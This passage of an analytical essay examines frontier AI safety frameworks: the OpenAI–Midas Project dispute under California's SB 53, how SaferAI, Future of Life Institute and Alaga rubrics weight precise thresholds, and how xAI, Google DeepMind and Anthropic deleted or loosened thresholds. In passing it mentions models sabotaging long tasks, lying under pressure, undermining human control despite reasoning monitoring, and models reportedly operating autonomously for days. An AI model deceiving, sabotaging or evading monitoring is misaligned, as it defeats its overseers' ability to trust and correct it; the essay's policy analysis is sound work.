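The literal reading would still have given OpenAI a way to proceed. Its framework accepts "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one possible argument that a model is safe from misalignment, but OpenAI would have had to make that argument in a report and support it with evidence. The wording therefore determined who carried the burden of proof. OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by adding "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" or "only if the model also has long-range autonomy". Only the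 second wording would have required a test for long-range autonomy.

### Penalties and changes since February

California's SB 53 had taken effect in January, so the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own policy. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The law covers breaches of a company's own framework and misleading statements about compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but the total could reach several million depending on how serious the violations are and how long they last. Gallagher considers this a weak deterrent for a company valued at $730 billion. Bad publicity might well cost OpenAI more than the penalties. The California Attorney General's office said it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

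The Hugging Face incident revived the argument because the models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston told Nolan that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. By September, OpenAI had strengthened its practices by monitoring all of Astra's internal work with tools and requiring models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. These measures are much closer to what the Midas Project had said was due in February.

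The wording has taken longer to change. OpenAI promised in February to make its meaning explicit in future versions, but was still using the April 2025 text when it rated Astra in September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said the company was working on a framework to codify its practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment testing and close monitoring among its measures for internal deployment.

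The legal position has also become less clear. OpenAI now names its Frontier Governance Framework, dated May 2026, and not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. This doesn't settle which text applied in February, but the newer document has no equivalent of the disputed line about misalignment safeguards. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations", tailored to each model "as appropriate". In a similar case under that text, the Midas Project could argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, but it would have much more trouble identifying a specific promise the company had broken.

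## How do published rubrics turn specificity into a score?

Exact thresholds earn little in the rubrics outsiders have designed to grade frameworks. Under the most detailed rubric, a typical company that put a clear number on every capability threshold would gain about two points out of 100. The other two rubrics don't assign precision a fixed value.

### Seven letters, 65 percentages or a panel

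Alaga and colleagues would give each framework seven grades from A to F. Two concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility and robustness). Three concern whether the company will follow it (feasibility, compliance and the empowerment of the people who implement it), and two concern whether outsiders can check (transparency and external scrutiny). Clarity and comprehensiveness come under transparency, so a precise threshold mainly helps that grade. The threshold's placement affects the credibility grade, which depends on the evidence behind a company's threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards.

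With separate grades, a reader could see that a framework with an A for transparency and a D for credibility was exact but probably inadequate. But if a rival got the reverse, the rubric wouldn't show which framework was better, because Alaga and colleagues set no weights, though they accept that the seven criteria probably aren't equally important. They only proposed the rubric, and the grades in their paper are made-up samples.

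Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, give each company a single percentage score. The March 2026 version of their study rates twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100 percent. Firm promises score higher than wording such as "we may consider", although on some criteria an outside audit can make up for a weak promise. SaferAI updated its ratings in July, so the current scores may differ.

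In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine companies in six domains. One domain is safety frameworks, for which the institute adopted SaferAI's four-part structure. Thresholds fall under the part called "risk analysis and evaluation". A company does well there if it has turned its risk tolerance into pairs of key risk indicators and key control indicators, so that a particular test result triggers a particular standard for the safeguards. But the experts don't grade this part separately. They read the evidence on all four parts, decide for themselves how much each one matters, and give a single letter grade for the domain. The institute then averages the experts' grades.

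A panel can therefore withhold credit for a specific figure that doesn't bind anyone. xAI's framework refers to misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and SaferAI gives it 50 percent for a qualitative risk tolerance, one of the best scores on that criterion. The Future of Life Institute gives xAI's framework as a whole a D. One complaint is that xAI names no decision-maker or oversight body, which leaves its thresholds "effectively non-binding". That criticism seems fair, but xAI can't tell from the D how much a better threshold would have raised its grade.

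### What earns credit for precision

SaferAI scores KRIs and KCIs separately, giving each one score for a description in words and another for a number. "Containment" means security against theft of the model, and "deployment" means safeguards against misuse. The shares and scores below come from the detailed table in the paper's appendix.

| Criterion | What a company must provide | Share of total score | Highest score |
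|---|---|---|---|
| KRI, qualitative | At least one indicator for each risk, "precise enough to provide a clear signal" and matched to the tests the company runs | 2.2% | 50% |
| KRI, quantitative | At least one numerical threshold for each risk, measurable before release; some credit for a measurable indicator without a threshold | 2.2% | 25% |
| Containment KCI, qualitative | For each KRI threshold, a described level of security | 0.9% | 90% |
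| Containment KCI, quantitative | The same, with a figure | 0.9% | 50% |
| Deployment KCI, qualitative | For each KRI threshold, a described level of protection against misuse | 0.9% | 75% |
| Deployment KCI, quantitative | The same, with a figure | 0.9% | 10% |

A KCI in this sense is a standard that all the safeguards together must meet, so a list of measures doesn't count as one. OpenAI's long list of security practices scores 50 percent on a separate criterion for clearly defined measures, but OpenAI gets only 10 percent on the qualitative containment KCI because it doesn't say how secure the result has to be.

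Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic score 25 percent on quantitative KRIs, the highest of the twelve companies, and the other eight score 10 percent or less. OpenAI earns its score with a numerical threshold for AI self-improvement, "one fifth of the time", but it gives a number for only one of its three risk areas. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift", and it gets credit for explaining that a controlled trial can measure uplift, even though it never says how much uplift is material.

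Giving some credit for a measurable quantity is reasonable, since Amazon could turn it into a threshold just by adding a cutoff. But someone who saw only the two scores would think OpenAI and Amazon had been equally precise.

Scores for quantitative deployment KCIs are even lower, with no company above 10 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a maximum jailbreak success rate of 1 percent would qualify. They count only what appears in a framework, so OpenAI would get no credit for requiring a filter for GPT-5.3-Codex to catch 90 percent of cybersecurity content, because that requirement is in a system card. They exclude system cards because each describes one model at one time, while a framework is a lasting commitment. OpenAI could choose a lower figure for its next model without breaking any promise. Still, a low score under this rule doesn't show that a company has no numerical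 standards.

The choice of document matters for Anthropic too. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework puts figures on the harms it covers, including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. The Future of Life Institute showed its reviewers this document alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI assessed only the policy, which it considered more comprehensive.

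### How much is a number worth?

SaferAI's weights are nested. Risk analysis and evaluation makes up a quarter of the total score. Within that quarter, 65 percent is for putting the risk tolerance into practice, 30 percent of that is for KRIs, and 45 percent of the KRI score is for quantitative thresholds. The share of the total is therefore:

0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.45 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percent

No company has yet scored 100 percent on this criterion, and doing so would raise its total only modestly. A company that went from 10 percent to 100 percent would add 0.9 × 2.2, or about two percentage points, to its total. The median company would rise from 18 percent to 20 percent.

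A quantitative deployment KCI is worth even less:

0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.50 ≈ 0.0085, or 0.85 percent

By comparison, a board committee that oversees risk decisions is worth 2.5 percent. A "strong tone from the top" is worth 0.83 percent, almost as much as a measurable limit on successful misuse. A company can earn this credit by expressing commitment to managing risk, for example in an introduction.

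Five of the criteria explicitly require numbers: two for risk tolerance, one for KRIs and two for KCIs. They make up about 8.6 percent of the total score, so a company could in principle score 91 percent without stating any figures.

These calculations understate the value of precise wording, because it can improve several scores at once. Suppose a company has only vague promises like the invented one about "meaningful help to cybercriminals", and scores 25 percent on the qualitative criteria for KRIs and deployment KCIs and zero on the quantitative ones. If it then writes a version as exact as the one with the 60-person trial for every risk it covers, and gets full marks on all four criteria, its total rises by about 5.3 points. Two related criteria, worth another 3.25 percent each, cover whether the company firmly promises to stop if its safeguards fall short and whether it shows that each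 pair of thresholds keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance.

Even so, KRIs, KCIs, justifications and promises to stop together account for only 16.25 percent of the score. SaferAI based its criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a threshold is one part of a much larger system. An exact threshold won't do much good if nobody has the authority to enforce it, so a low weight makes sense for a grade of the whole framework. But a reader who wants to know what would make a company delay a release will learn very little from the total and much more from the scores on the individual criteria.

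Companies also have less good practice to copy here than elsewhere. According to the paper's summary table, a company that adopted the best existing provision on every point would score 75 percent for governance but only 28 percent for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that suitable methods for analysing risk may not exist yet, whereas companies could borrow governance practices from banks or airlines. Such methods may be missing for risk tolerances, which require estimates of probability, but this explanation is less convincing for deployment KCIs, because OpenAI already measures how often its filters and monitors fail.

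### Why Meta ranks above Google DeepMind

In the paper's summary table, Meta scores 21 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Most people who follow AI safety would probably have expected Google DeepMind to score higher. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta.

Stelling and colleagues attribute their result to the wording of the frameworks. Meta commits more explicitly to working out how harm could occur and to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind more often uses discretionary language, such as saying that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also count things like safety research and reports on particular models, where the wording of a framework matters less.

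Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind despite scoring zero on quantitative KRIs, where Google DeepMind scores 10 percent. If Google DeepMind got full marks on that criterion, its score would rise to 22 percent and overtake Meta's.

The gap is also too small to mean much, because the paper's own tables differ by more than that. For risk analysis and evaluation, Meta leads Google DeepMind by 6 points in the summary table (27 percent to 21 percent) but by 12 points in the detailed table (30 percent to 18 percent). OpenAI has the highest score in the summary table, at 28 percent, but in the detailed table it has 25 percent and Meta leads. Some companies revised their frameworks during the study and SaferAI rescored them, so one table may contain older scores.

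The broad ranking looks more reliable. Five companies' frameworks appear in both SaferAI's summary table and the Future of Life Institute's index, and the two rankings agree on nine of the ten possible pairs, all except Meta and Google DeepMind. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because SaferAI supplied some of the institute's evidence. The institute also graded newer versions of several frameworks.

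The scores on the two lists aren't comparable. Anthropic leads both, with 34 percent from SaferAI and a B− on the other. SaferAI deliberately uses a standard that it doesn't expect companies to meet yet, so 34 percent is a good result on its scale, even though it looks like a failing grade.

### Would another grader give the same score?

Graders who penalise companies for vague words like "meaningful" should be careful about using vague words in their own scales. On SaferAI's scale, a company gets 25 percent if it has "partially addressed" a criterion and provided "limited information", and 50 percent if it has "moderately addressed" the criterion and provided "decent information". Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary isn't always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree.

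The graders use the same label for two different scores in their explanations of Amazon's results. They write that Amazon "partially addressed" the criterion on covering known risks and give it 25 percent, as the scale requires. They use the same phrase for Amazon's qualitative deployment KCI but give it 50 percent. Either one of these is a mistake, or the graders didn't treat the labels as definitions.

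The scores for promises to halt development are also inconsistent. The paper's discussion of results gives Meta and OpenAI 50 percent each, but its detailed table gives Meta 75 percent and OpenAI 25 percent. This criterion has a weight of 3.25 percent, so moving one step in the middle of the scale changes a company's total by 0.8 points, which is most of the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

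Letter grades have the same weakness. In the rubric that Alaga and colleagues propose, a D means the company's effort is "not commensurate with the stakes", an E that it is "clearly not commensurate", and an F that it is "far from commensurate". Two graders could agree on everything in a framework and still choose different letters. The limitations that Alaga and colleagues list include inconsistent scores and the difficulty of telling the six tiers apart.

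The Future of Life Institute also gives its reviewers descriptions of each grade. In the domain for current harms, a B allows "rare" moderate failures and a C "occasional" ones. Its findings can be just as loose. It reports in one place that companies' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and in another that thresholds are "rarely quantitative", which could describe quite different situations. The report also lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in the text.

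Having several people score the same frameworks separately and comparing the results would show how much this matters. SaferAI instead had one researcher make the first assessment in three of the four areas and another do so for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were "minimal". This probably removed many errors. But people who have seen and discussed a colleague's score tend to agree more than people who start from scratch, so the team's final agreement doesn't show whether a new team would reach the same result.

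The Future of Life Institute's reviewers each give their own grades, but the institute publishes only the average. Three reviewers who all give a C produce the same average as three who give a B, a C and a D. The evidence is much more ambiguous in the second case, but readers can't tell the two cases apart. The institute could publish the range of grades without revealing which reviewer gave which.

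Alaga and colleagues propose three grading methods: a survey of outside researchers, an audit by someone with access to confidential information and key staff, and a Delphi study. In the Delphi study, graders fill in a survey, discuss their reasons at a workshop, and can then change their grades. If the organisers published both rounds, readers could see how much the graders disagreed at first and how much of that disagreement discussion resolved.

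Random disagreement matters less when there are many criteria, because a high score on one tends to cancel out a low score on another. If two graders typically differ by 15 points on each criterion, and neither is consistently more generous, their totals under SaferAI's weights would typically differ by only about 2 points. That is enough to reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, or of Anthropic and OpenAI, since each pair is one point apart, but it wouldn't bring Anthropic near the median.

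Consistent generosity is more serious because it doesn't cancel out. A grader who always chose the next step up would raise a company's score from 25 percent on every criterion to 50 percent. The ranking might hardly change, but there would be much less support for the conclusion that companies' thresholds are mostly vague.

SaferAI does much better on openness. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it publishes the score, its reasoning, any relevant quotations and usually a suggestion for improvement, so anyone can check its work. For example, SaferAI describes Amazon's thresholds as "grounded in risk modelling" in one entry, but reports finding no description of risk modelling in Amazon's framework in another. The first entry also omits the "non-" from Amazon's phrase "non-subject matter expert", so the phrase refers to an expert instead of a novice. Outsiders couldn't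 find such errors in a rubric that published only its final scores, though it might contain just as many.

### Exact but inadequate

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a company has described a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could set its thresholds too high, or promise an outside audit and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. To detect these problems, graders would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

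In practice, the rubric doesn't separate specificity from quality. A company's approach must show "expertise" to score 75 percent on a criterion and "mastery" to score 90 percent, and a grader can't decide whether it does without judging quality. The criterion about showing that the thresholds keep risk within the company's tolerance is also partly about quality, because a good answer requires evidence and a stated level of confidence.

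Three hypothetical companies measure how much a model raises novices' success rate in a cyberattack exercise. The first will act if the rate rises by 15 percentage points, and gives good reasons for that figure. The second will act at 80 percentage points and gives no reasons. The third will act if there is "meaningful uplift". If each company sets its thresholds this way for every risk, the first two could each earn the full 2.2 points for a quantitative KRI, and the first could earn up to 3.25 more for its reasons. The third would get little or nothing on either criterion.

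The second company would therefore score higher than the third, even though the second company's threshold is so high that it might never have to act. This makes some sense, because critics can point out that 80 is absurd but have nothing definite to criticise in "meaningful". But someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the second company is safer.

Under Alaga and colleagues' rubric, the second company might get a good grade for transparency and a terrible one for credibility. Those two grades would describe it much better. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could also mark it down, since they can weigh the evidence however they like.

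But credibility is much harder to grade. Almost anyone can check whether a framework contains a number, but deciding whether that number should be 15 or 25 takes knowledge of cyberattacks, how people use AI models and how well the exercise represents a real attack. Even then, experts may disagree. Alaga and colleagues expect that the need for such judgement could limit how many people can credibly grade a framework.

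## What has happened to precise thresholds after publication?

Google DeepMind and xAI have deleted most of the figures they once attached to their thresholds, and neither has explained why. Some of these figures were poor choices. xAI's first draft contained example limits that existing models had already passed, and its later targets had little to do with catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's figures were more sensible, so their removal is harder to explain. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and openly gave its competitors as the reason. OpenAI has kept the fivefold speed-up in its AI-research threshold since April 2025, although it is now rewriting the framework.

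### Limits that models had already passed

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework with placeholder limits for six tests of biological and cyber abilities. Each limit was written as "X%" with an example in brackets, and xAI planned to choose the real figures later.

| Test | Example limit | Scores xAI listed for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | Best model 35.4%, expert virologists 22.1% |
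| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in protocols) | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 30% | Leading model 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cyber knowledge) | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

xAI listed model scores for four of the tests, and all four were above the example limits. Two of them belonged to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. On Cybench the gap was small, since the test has 40 puzzles and the leading model had solved only two more than the limit allowed. That model had ten attempts at each puzzle. xAI didn't say how many its own model, Grok, would get.

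xAI's low limits weren't necessarily a mistake, because it meant them to test its safeguards. It would consider the safeguards adequate only if Grok scored within the limits, so a knowledgeable model could pass by refusing dangerous questions. That makes the limits closer to key control indicators (KCIs) than to key risk indicators (KRIs). This makes some sense for virology, but many people solve hacking puzzles for harmless reasons, and a model that refused to help with them would be less useful for defence. The approach can also miss jailbreaks, as could OpenAI's old practice of retesting models with safeguards in place.

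xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and the final framework in August. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded the draft's limits, and that the final version no longer contained them. This looks bad for xAI, but it doesn't prove that xAI broke a promise or deleted the limits because of Grok 4. The figures were only examples, and the draft covered only models that were "not currently in development" in February, which may have excluded Grok 4. To know whether Grok 4 would have failed xAI's test, one would also need its scores with the safeguards switched on. And xAI could see from its own table in February that any competitive model would probably exceed the Cybench limit unless it refused to answer.

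In its 20 August version, xAI (2025) still listed most of the same benchmarks, but without limits. For cyberattacks, it relied on outside assessments that placed its models below a human professional at realistic tasks involving long chains of exploits, so it applied only its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests. In six months, xAI had replaced a limit that Grok 4 exceeded with a standard that it judged its models hadn't met. The new standard may well be a better guide to danger, because real attacks are more like those tasks than like puzzles. But xAI didn't say what result would count as matching a professional.

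xAI also weakened some of its promises about its response. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent threat and "would" shut down a system that was making a catastrophe unjustifiably more likely. In August, both became "may". The draft's promises were already hedged, because xAI had introduced them as steps it would "potentially" take. More clearly, xAI dropped its commitment to have outside experts attack Grok's safeguards. In the August version, xAI says only that it may give such experts unredacted copies of its publications.

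Magic, an AI coding start-up, used a benchmark as an early warning rather than a direct measure of danger. In its 2024 policy, it promised to introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming skill. Other companies' leading models passed 50 percent within a year, which made the figure a poor marker of the frontier, but only the scores of Magic's own models could trigger the promise. LiveCodeBench's maintainers also keep adding problems, so a model's score depends on which problems the evaluator uses. Magic's policy was still on METR's list in December 2025.

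### Exact targets for the wrong things

xAI's August framework did contain two numerical targets that a model had to meet before release:

- It had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.
- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, drawn from a private test that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

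The MASK figure came from the February draft. xAI dropped four other example limits from the same part of that draft. Those limits concerned whether a model valued power, spreading copies of similar AI systems, or protecting its own values from change.

Both targets are clear, but their validity is doubtful. A model that lied in 49 percent of the MASK tests would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on AI Lab Watch's blog, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That claim is slightly too strong, because developers rely partly on a model's answers to notice when something is wrong. But a model could answer every MASK question honestly and still sabotage a long task.

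The limit on restricted questions is more relevant, but it applies to an average, so a model can pass while still giving the answers that matter most. A model that refuses 24 questions out of 25 passes even if it always answers the one about the hardest step in making a pathogen. If a model instead has a 4.9 percent chance of answering any restricted question on each attempt, someone who asks the same question 20 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting an answer. xAI also didn't specify whether the questions included jailbreak attempts.

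Even so, this was a rare numerical limit on how often safeguards may fail. Stelling and colleagues write that no company has set a measurable threshold of this kind, but xAI's limit seems to be one. It covers only biology and chemistry, however, and doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability.

xAI soon had to apply the targets to Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company decided that the model's MASK results didn't pose serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But its rule made no exception for coding models. xAI also didn't say whether the model had met the target for restricted questions. The exact wording made these problems easy to spot, but xAI could still release the model.

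In December, xAI (2025) rewrote the framework to comply with California's law and kept both targets. It also replaced its own definition of a catastrophe with the law's, which is stricter. The threshold for human harm fell from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the financial figure stayed the same.

In the version dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped both targets from its sections on risk and acceptance criteria. There, xAI now refers to "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins" without defining either term or explaining the change. Much of the new wording resembles the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for measurable tiers, so xAI may have defined its tiers in an unpublished document.

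xAI's safeguards may have improved in the same period. In December, it relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent cyberattacks. By June, it also listed moderation filters, monitoring of how people use its models, and tests with public and private jailbreaks. If xAI actually uses all of these, its models may be better protected than when the framework had numbers in it.

### Google DeepMind's missing figures

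Google DeepMind made its main changes between version 2.0 (4 February 2025) and version 3.0 (22 September 2025), and kept the new wording below in version 3.1 (17 April 2026).

| Threshold | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The model "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | The model "has been used" to do so, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
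| Cyberattacks on poorly protected organisations | The model can "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks | No separate threshold |
| High-impact cyberattacks | The model cuts the overall cost or resources by "an order of magnitude or more" | The model gives "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor", substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm at severe scale |

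Google DeepMind's AI-research threshold lost its fixed baseline as well as the "2x", which was only an example. The February version compared progress with 2020–2024. Its replacement, "historical rates", could include more recent years, when progress may already have been faster, and this could raise the threshold. Suppose progress in 2025 was 1.5 times as fast as in 2020–2024. It would have to speed up by another third to reach double the 2020–2024 rate. But if a company required a doubling of the 2025 rate, progress would have to reach three times the 2020–2024 rate.

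The removal of "can or" may matter even more. A model could previously cross the threshold by being able to accelerate research that much, but now it has to have done so already. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches the main threshold, but it doesn't publish figures for them.

For cyberattacks, the new threshold is vaguer but not necessarily higher. If an attack cost $1 million with the AI tools of 2024, a model had to cut the cost to $100,000 to cross the old threshold. Under the new wording, a model that cut it only to $200,000 could cross the threshold if that let enough criminals afford severe attacks. The baseline is also stricter because Google DeepMind now compares the model with a world without generative AI instead of with 2024 tools, so help that older AI systems already provide counts toward the threshold.

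The weapons threshold is similar. It now includes people with moderate resources, and the help no longer has to be "significant" as long as the expected harm is severe. But Google DeepMind doesn't describe the reference scenarios, so readers can't tell what it tests.

Google DeepMind moved closer to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend as a basis for capability thresholds when it referred to expected harm. In principle this is an improvement, since cheap attacks matter mainly because of the damage they do. But a risk threshold needs a limit, and Google DeepMind doesn't say how much additional expected harm is too much. Expected harm is also harder to estimate than cost.

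Google DeepMind gave no reasons for these changes in version 3.0, which ends with a list of earlier versions and their dates. Press coverage focused on the additions. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025), for example, began its list of updates with a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale.

Google DeepMind's reason for removing the old figures is therefore unclear. They may have been too difficult to measure. METR later spent weeks inside Anthropic and still couldn't determine whether progress there had doubled, and evaluators rarely know what an attack costs. But removing the figures doesn't solve that problem, because Google DeepMind still needs the same evidence to decide whether progress has accelerated "substantially". The company may also have expected to cross the old thresholds soon, or its lawyers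 may have preferred looser wording. None of the framework's three versions contains evidence for or against these explanations.

The rest of the framework also became firmer in some ways and looser in others. In February, Google DeepMind warned that it might follow its own protocols only if other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in September, but it also began to count other companies' weaker safeguards as a reason why its own release might add little risk. Stelling and colleagues write that version 2.0 had no such provision, but it did have a narrower one, which let Google DeepMind adjust its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than others already available.

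Google DeepMind also became less definite about what happens after it assesses a model. It had said that it "will" update the safety case (the argument that a model's risks are low enough) after release, but later changed this to "may". The September version also omits a sentence saying that the response to a dangerous model might include pausing deployment or further development. An internal body still has to approve the safety case before an external release.

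In the April 2026 revision, Google DeepMind added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, to start managing some risks before they became severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes these but finds them imprecise. The new weapons threshold covers "significant" harm and the old one "severe" harm, but Google DeepMind doesn't explain the difference. The other new threshold applies when Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control, but it doesn't indicate which tests would decide this. Acting earlier is probably an improvement, even if outsiders can't tell exactly when Google DeepMind will act.

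### A promise that competitors made costly

Anthropic's version 3, of February 2026, differs because the company explained what it was giving up. In the previous version, which Stelling and colleagues quote, Anthropic described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3 removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

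In this case, Anthropic no longer wanted to accept the consequence of crossing the threshold while its competitors were free to ignore it, although there was nothing wrong with the measurement. Readers can disagree with that argument, but they can at least discuss it, which is hardly possible with Google DeepMind's "2x".

The old promise already had an exception for competition. If another developer produced a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Now that Anthropic has removed the promise altogether, it no longer has to show that any particular competitor has done this.

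Anthropic made its threshold for known weapons less specific, but its thresholds for new weapons and AI research are now unusually detailed. Even a more exact threshold may constrain the company less than before if crossing it no longer obliges the company to stop.

Anthropic set a sixfold safety buffer before it knew how to measure one, and it explained why it dropped the buffer in 2024. Other developers could learn about the limits of evaluation from that explanation.

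### What the scores and change logs reveal

Stelling and colleagues could follow two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, through a revision of their frameworks. They report which scores fell, but not by how much. xAI scored lower on getting outside checks of its safeguards and evaluations, involving auditors, handling emergencies, and sharing information. Google DeepMind scored lower on defining its thresholds and risk tolerance, monitoring its safeguards, and describing the internal bodies that advise on or challenge its decisions.

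SaferAI doesn't link the deletion of xAI's benchmark limits to a lower score. This may be because the limits were only examples, but someone who followed the scores alone could miss the change. SaferAI gives thresholds so little weight that cutting a company's score on them from 50 to 25 percent for describing thresholds in words would lower its total by only about half a point.

A lower score also doesn't show that a company has become less careful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes. Conversely, a company could keep an exact threshold in its framework but stop testing for it properly. Outsiders would need internal records, or an auditor with access to them, to know which had happened.

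Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to publish change logs that include their reasons. Without these, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards, particularly if the change comes shortly before an important release. They cite Anthropic's version 3 as evidence that companies can explain their changes. A log also takes little work, and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework had an appendix for one in its first version, in February 2025.

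Google DeepMind included its first itemised log of changes in version 3.1. It lists the new thresholds, the stronger security standard and several other changes, mostly without giving reasons. It does not list every change. Version 3.1 dropped an exploratory threshold, present in version 3.0, for models that could undermine human control even while their developer was monitoring their reasoning. The log records only that Google DeepMind merged the section on misalignment with the one on AI research, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to notice that the threshold had been removed.

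The most useful thing a company could add is whether its current models would have crossed the old threshold. Here is an invented entry for a deleted figure:

> We removed "2x" from our AI-research threshold because our three methods of measuring progress gave results between 1.2 and 2.6. Our best estimate is 1.7, so we don't believe we had crossed the old threshold, but we can't rule it out. We will keep the safeguards that the old threshold would have required until we have a better measure.

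An outsider could then see that measurement was the problem, that the company was close to the line, and that the new wording hadn't reduced its safeguards. A company that had already crossed the old line would have to admit it or risk penalties under California's law for making a false statement about its own framework.

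## Should vagueness count as a defect or as prudent hedging?

Vague wording is easiest to defend when nobody knows where a threshold belongs and someone other than the company decides what the wording means. The first condition is often met, but companies almost always interpret their own wording. Some arguments for flexibility are good, but most of them support less burdensome responses, provisional figures or outside judges, and give little support to vague thresholds.

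### Why vagueness looks like a defect

Everyone can agree with a company's promise to act on "meaningful uplift" because each reader can imagine a different amount. Disagreement over what the promise means starts once a model is ready. By then the company has paid for the training, customers may be waiting, and a competitor may be about to release something similar, so the company has to interpret its promise just when a lenient interpretation would benefit it most. OpenAI's dispute with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex followed this pattern.

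This can happen without dishonesty, because people who have worked on a model for a year may sincerely find the reassuring interpretation more convincing. If they had written down a numerical threshold, they would at least notice that they were changing their minds.

Vagueness also makes it harder to prepare, because a security team can hardly plan safeguards without knowing how strong they must be or when it will need them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that dealing with the most severe risks can take a lot of resources and lead time, so it helps to set thresholds before development starts. It warns that without them, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc.

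When thresholds are vague, outsiders mainly lose the chance to object early. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that never states how much risk it accepts still decides this through its choice of safeguards, but in a way third parties can hardly examine. A stated limit also makes it obvious when the company loosens it. For example, critics could see that Google DeepMind had deleted the figure "2x". If the company had written "substantially" from the start, it could have become more lenient without changing the text.

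If graders criticise companies for weakening exact promises but overlook promises that were always vague, a company's safest policy is never to make exact promises. To avoid creating this incentive, graders have to count the original vagueness against a company too.

Alaga and colleagues also worry about "safety washing", in which companies make their frameworks sound better than they are. Most people lack the expertise to tell. Vague language makes this easy, since any company can promise "rigorous" testing, whereas keeping a promise to test 60 people before every release costs money.

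### Why companies want room to move

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Holden Karnofsky led development of the policy version that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky thinks the old strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

The argument for treating vagueness as prudent hedging is that companies can't reliably foresee the situations their commitments will apply to. An exact commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it anticipated the situation correctly, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. Because the field changes every few months, companies will often anticipate wrongly.

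If a threshold is too high, a dangerous model stays below it, and people may be falsely reassured. If it is too low, staff spend months on safeguards for a harmless model, and they may come to resent the policy and do the minimum its wording requires. An exact goal can also draw effort away from whatever it leaves out. A company that has promised to prevent theft of its model's weights might neglect ordinary security problems that matter just as much.

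These drawbacks are real, but a company can admit uncertainty without being vague. Suppose its experts think the danger begins between 15 and 25 percentage points of uplift. The company could say so and promise to act at 25 at the latest. Readers would then know how unsure the company was and the latest point at which it would act, neither of which they can learn from a threshold like "meaningful uplift".

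Anthropic's second argument concerns the company's own bias. GovAI explains that reaching one of the higher thresholds in the old policy would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one, which could have misled people about the risk.

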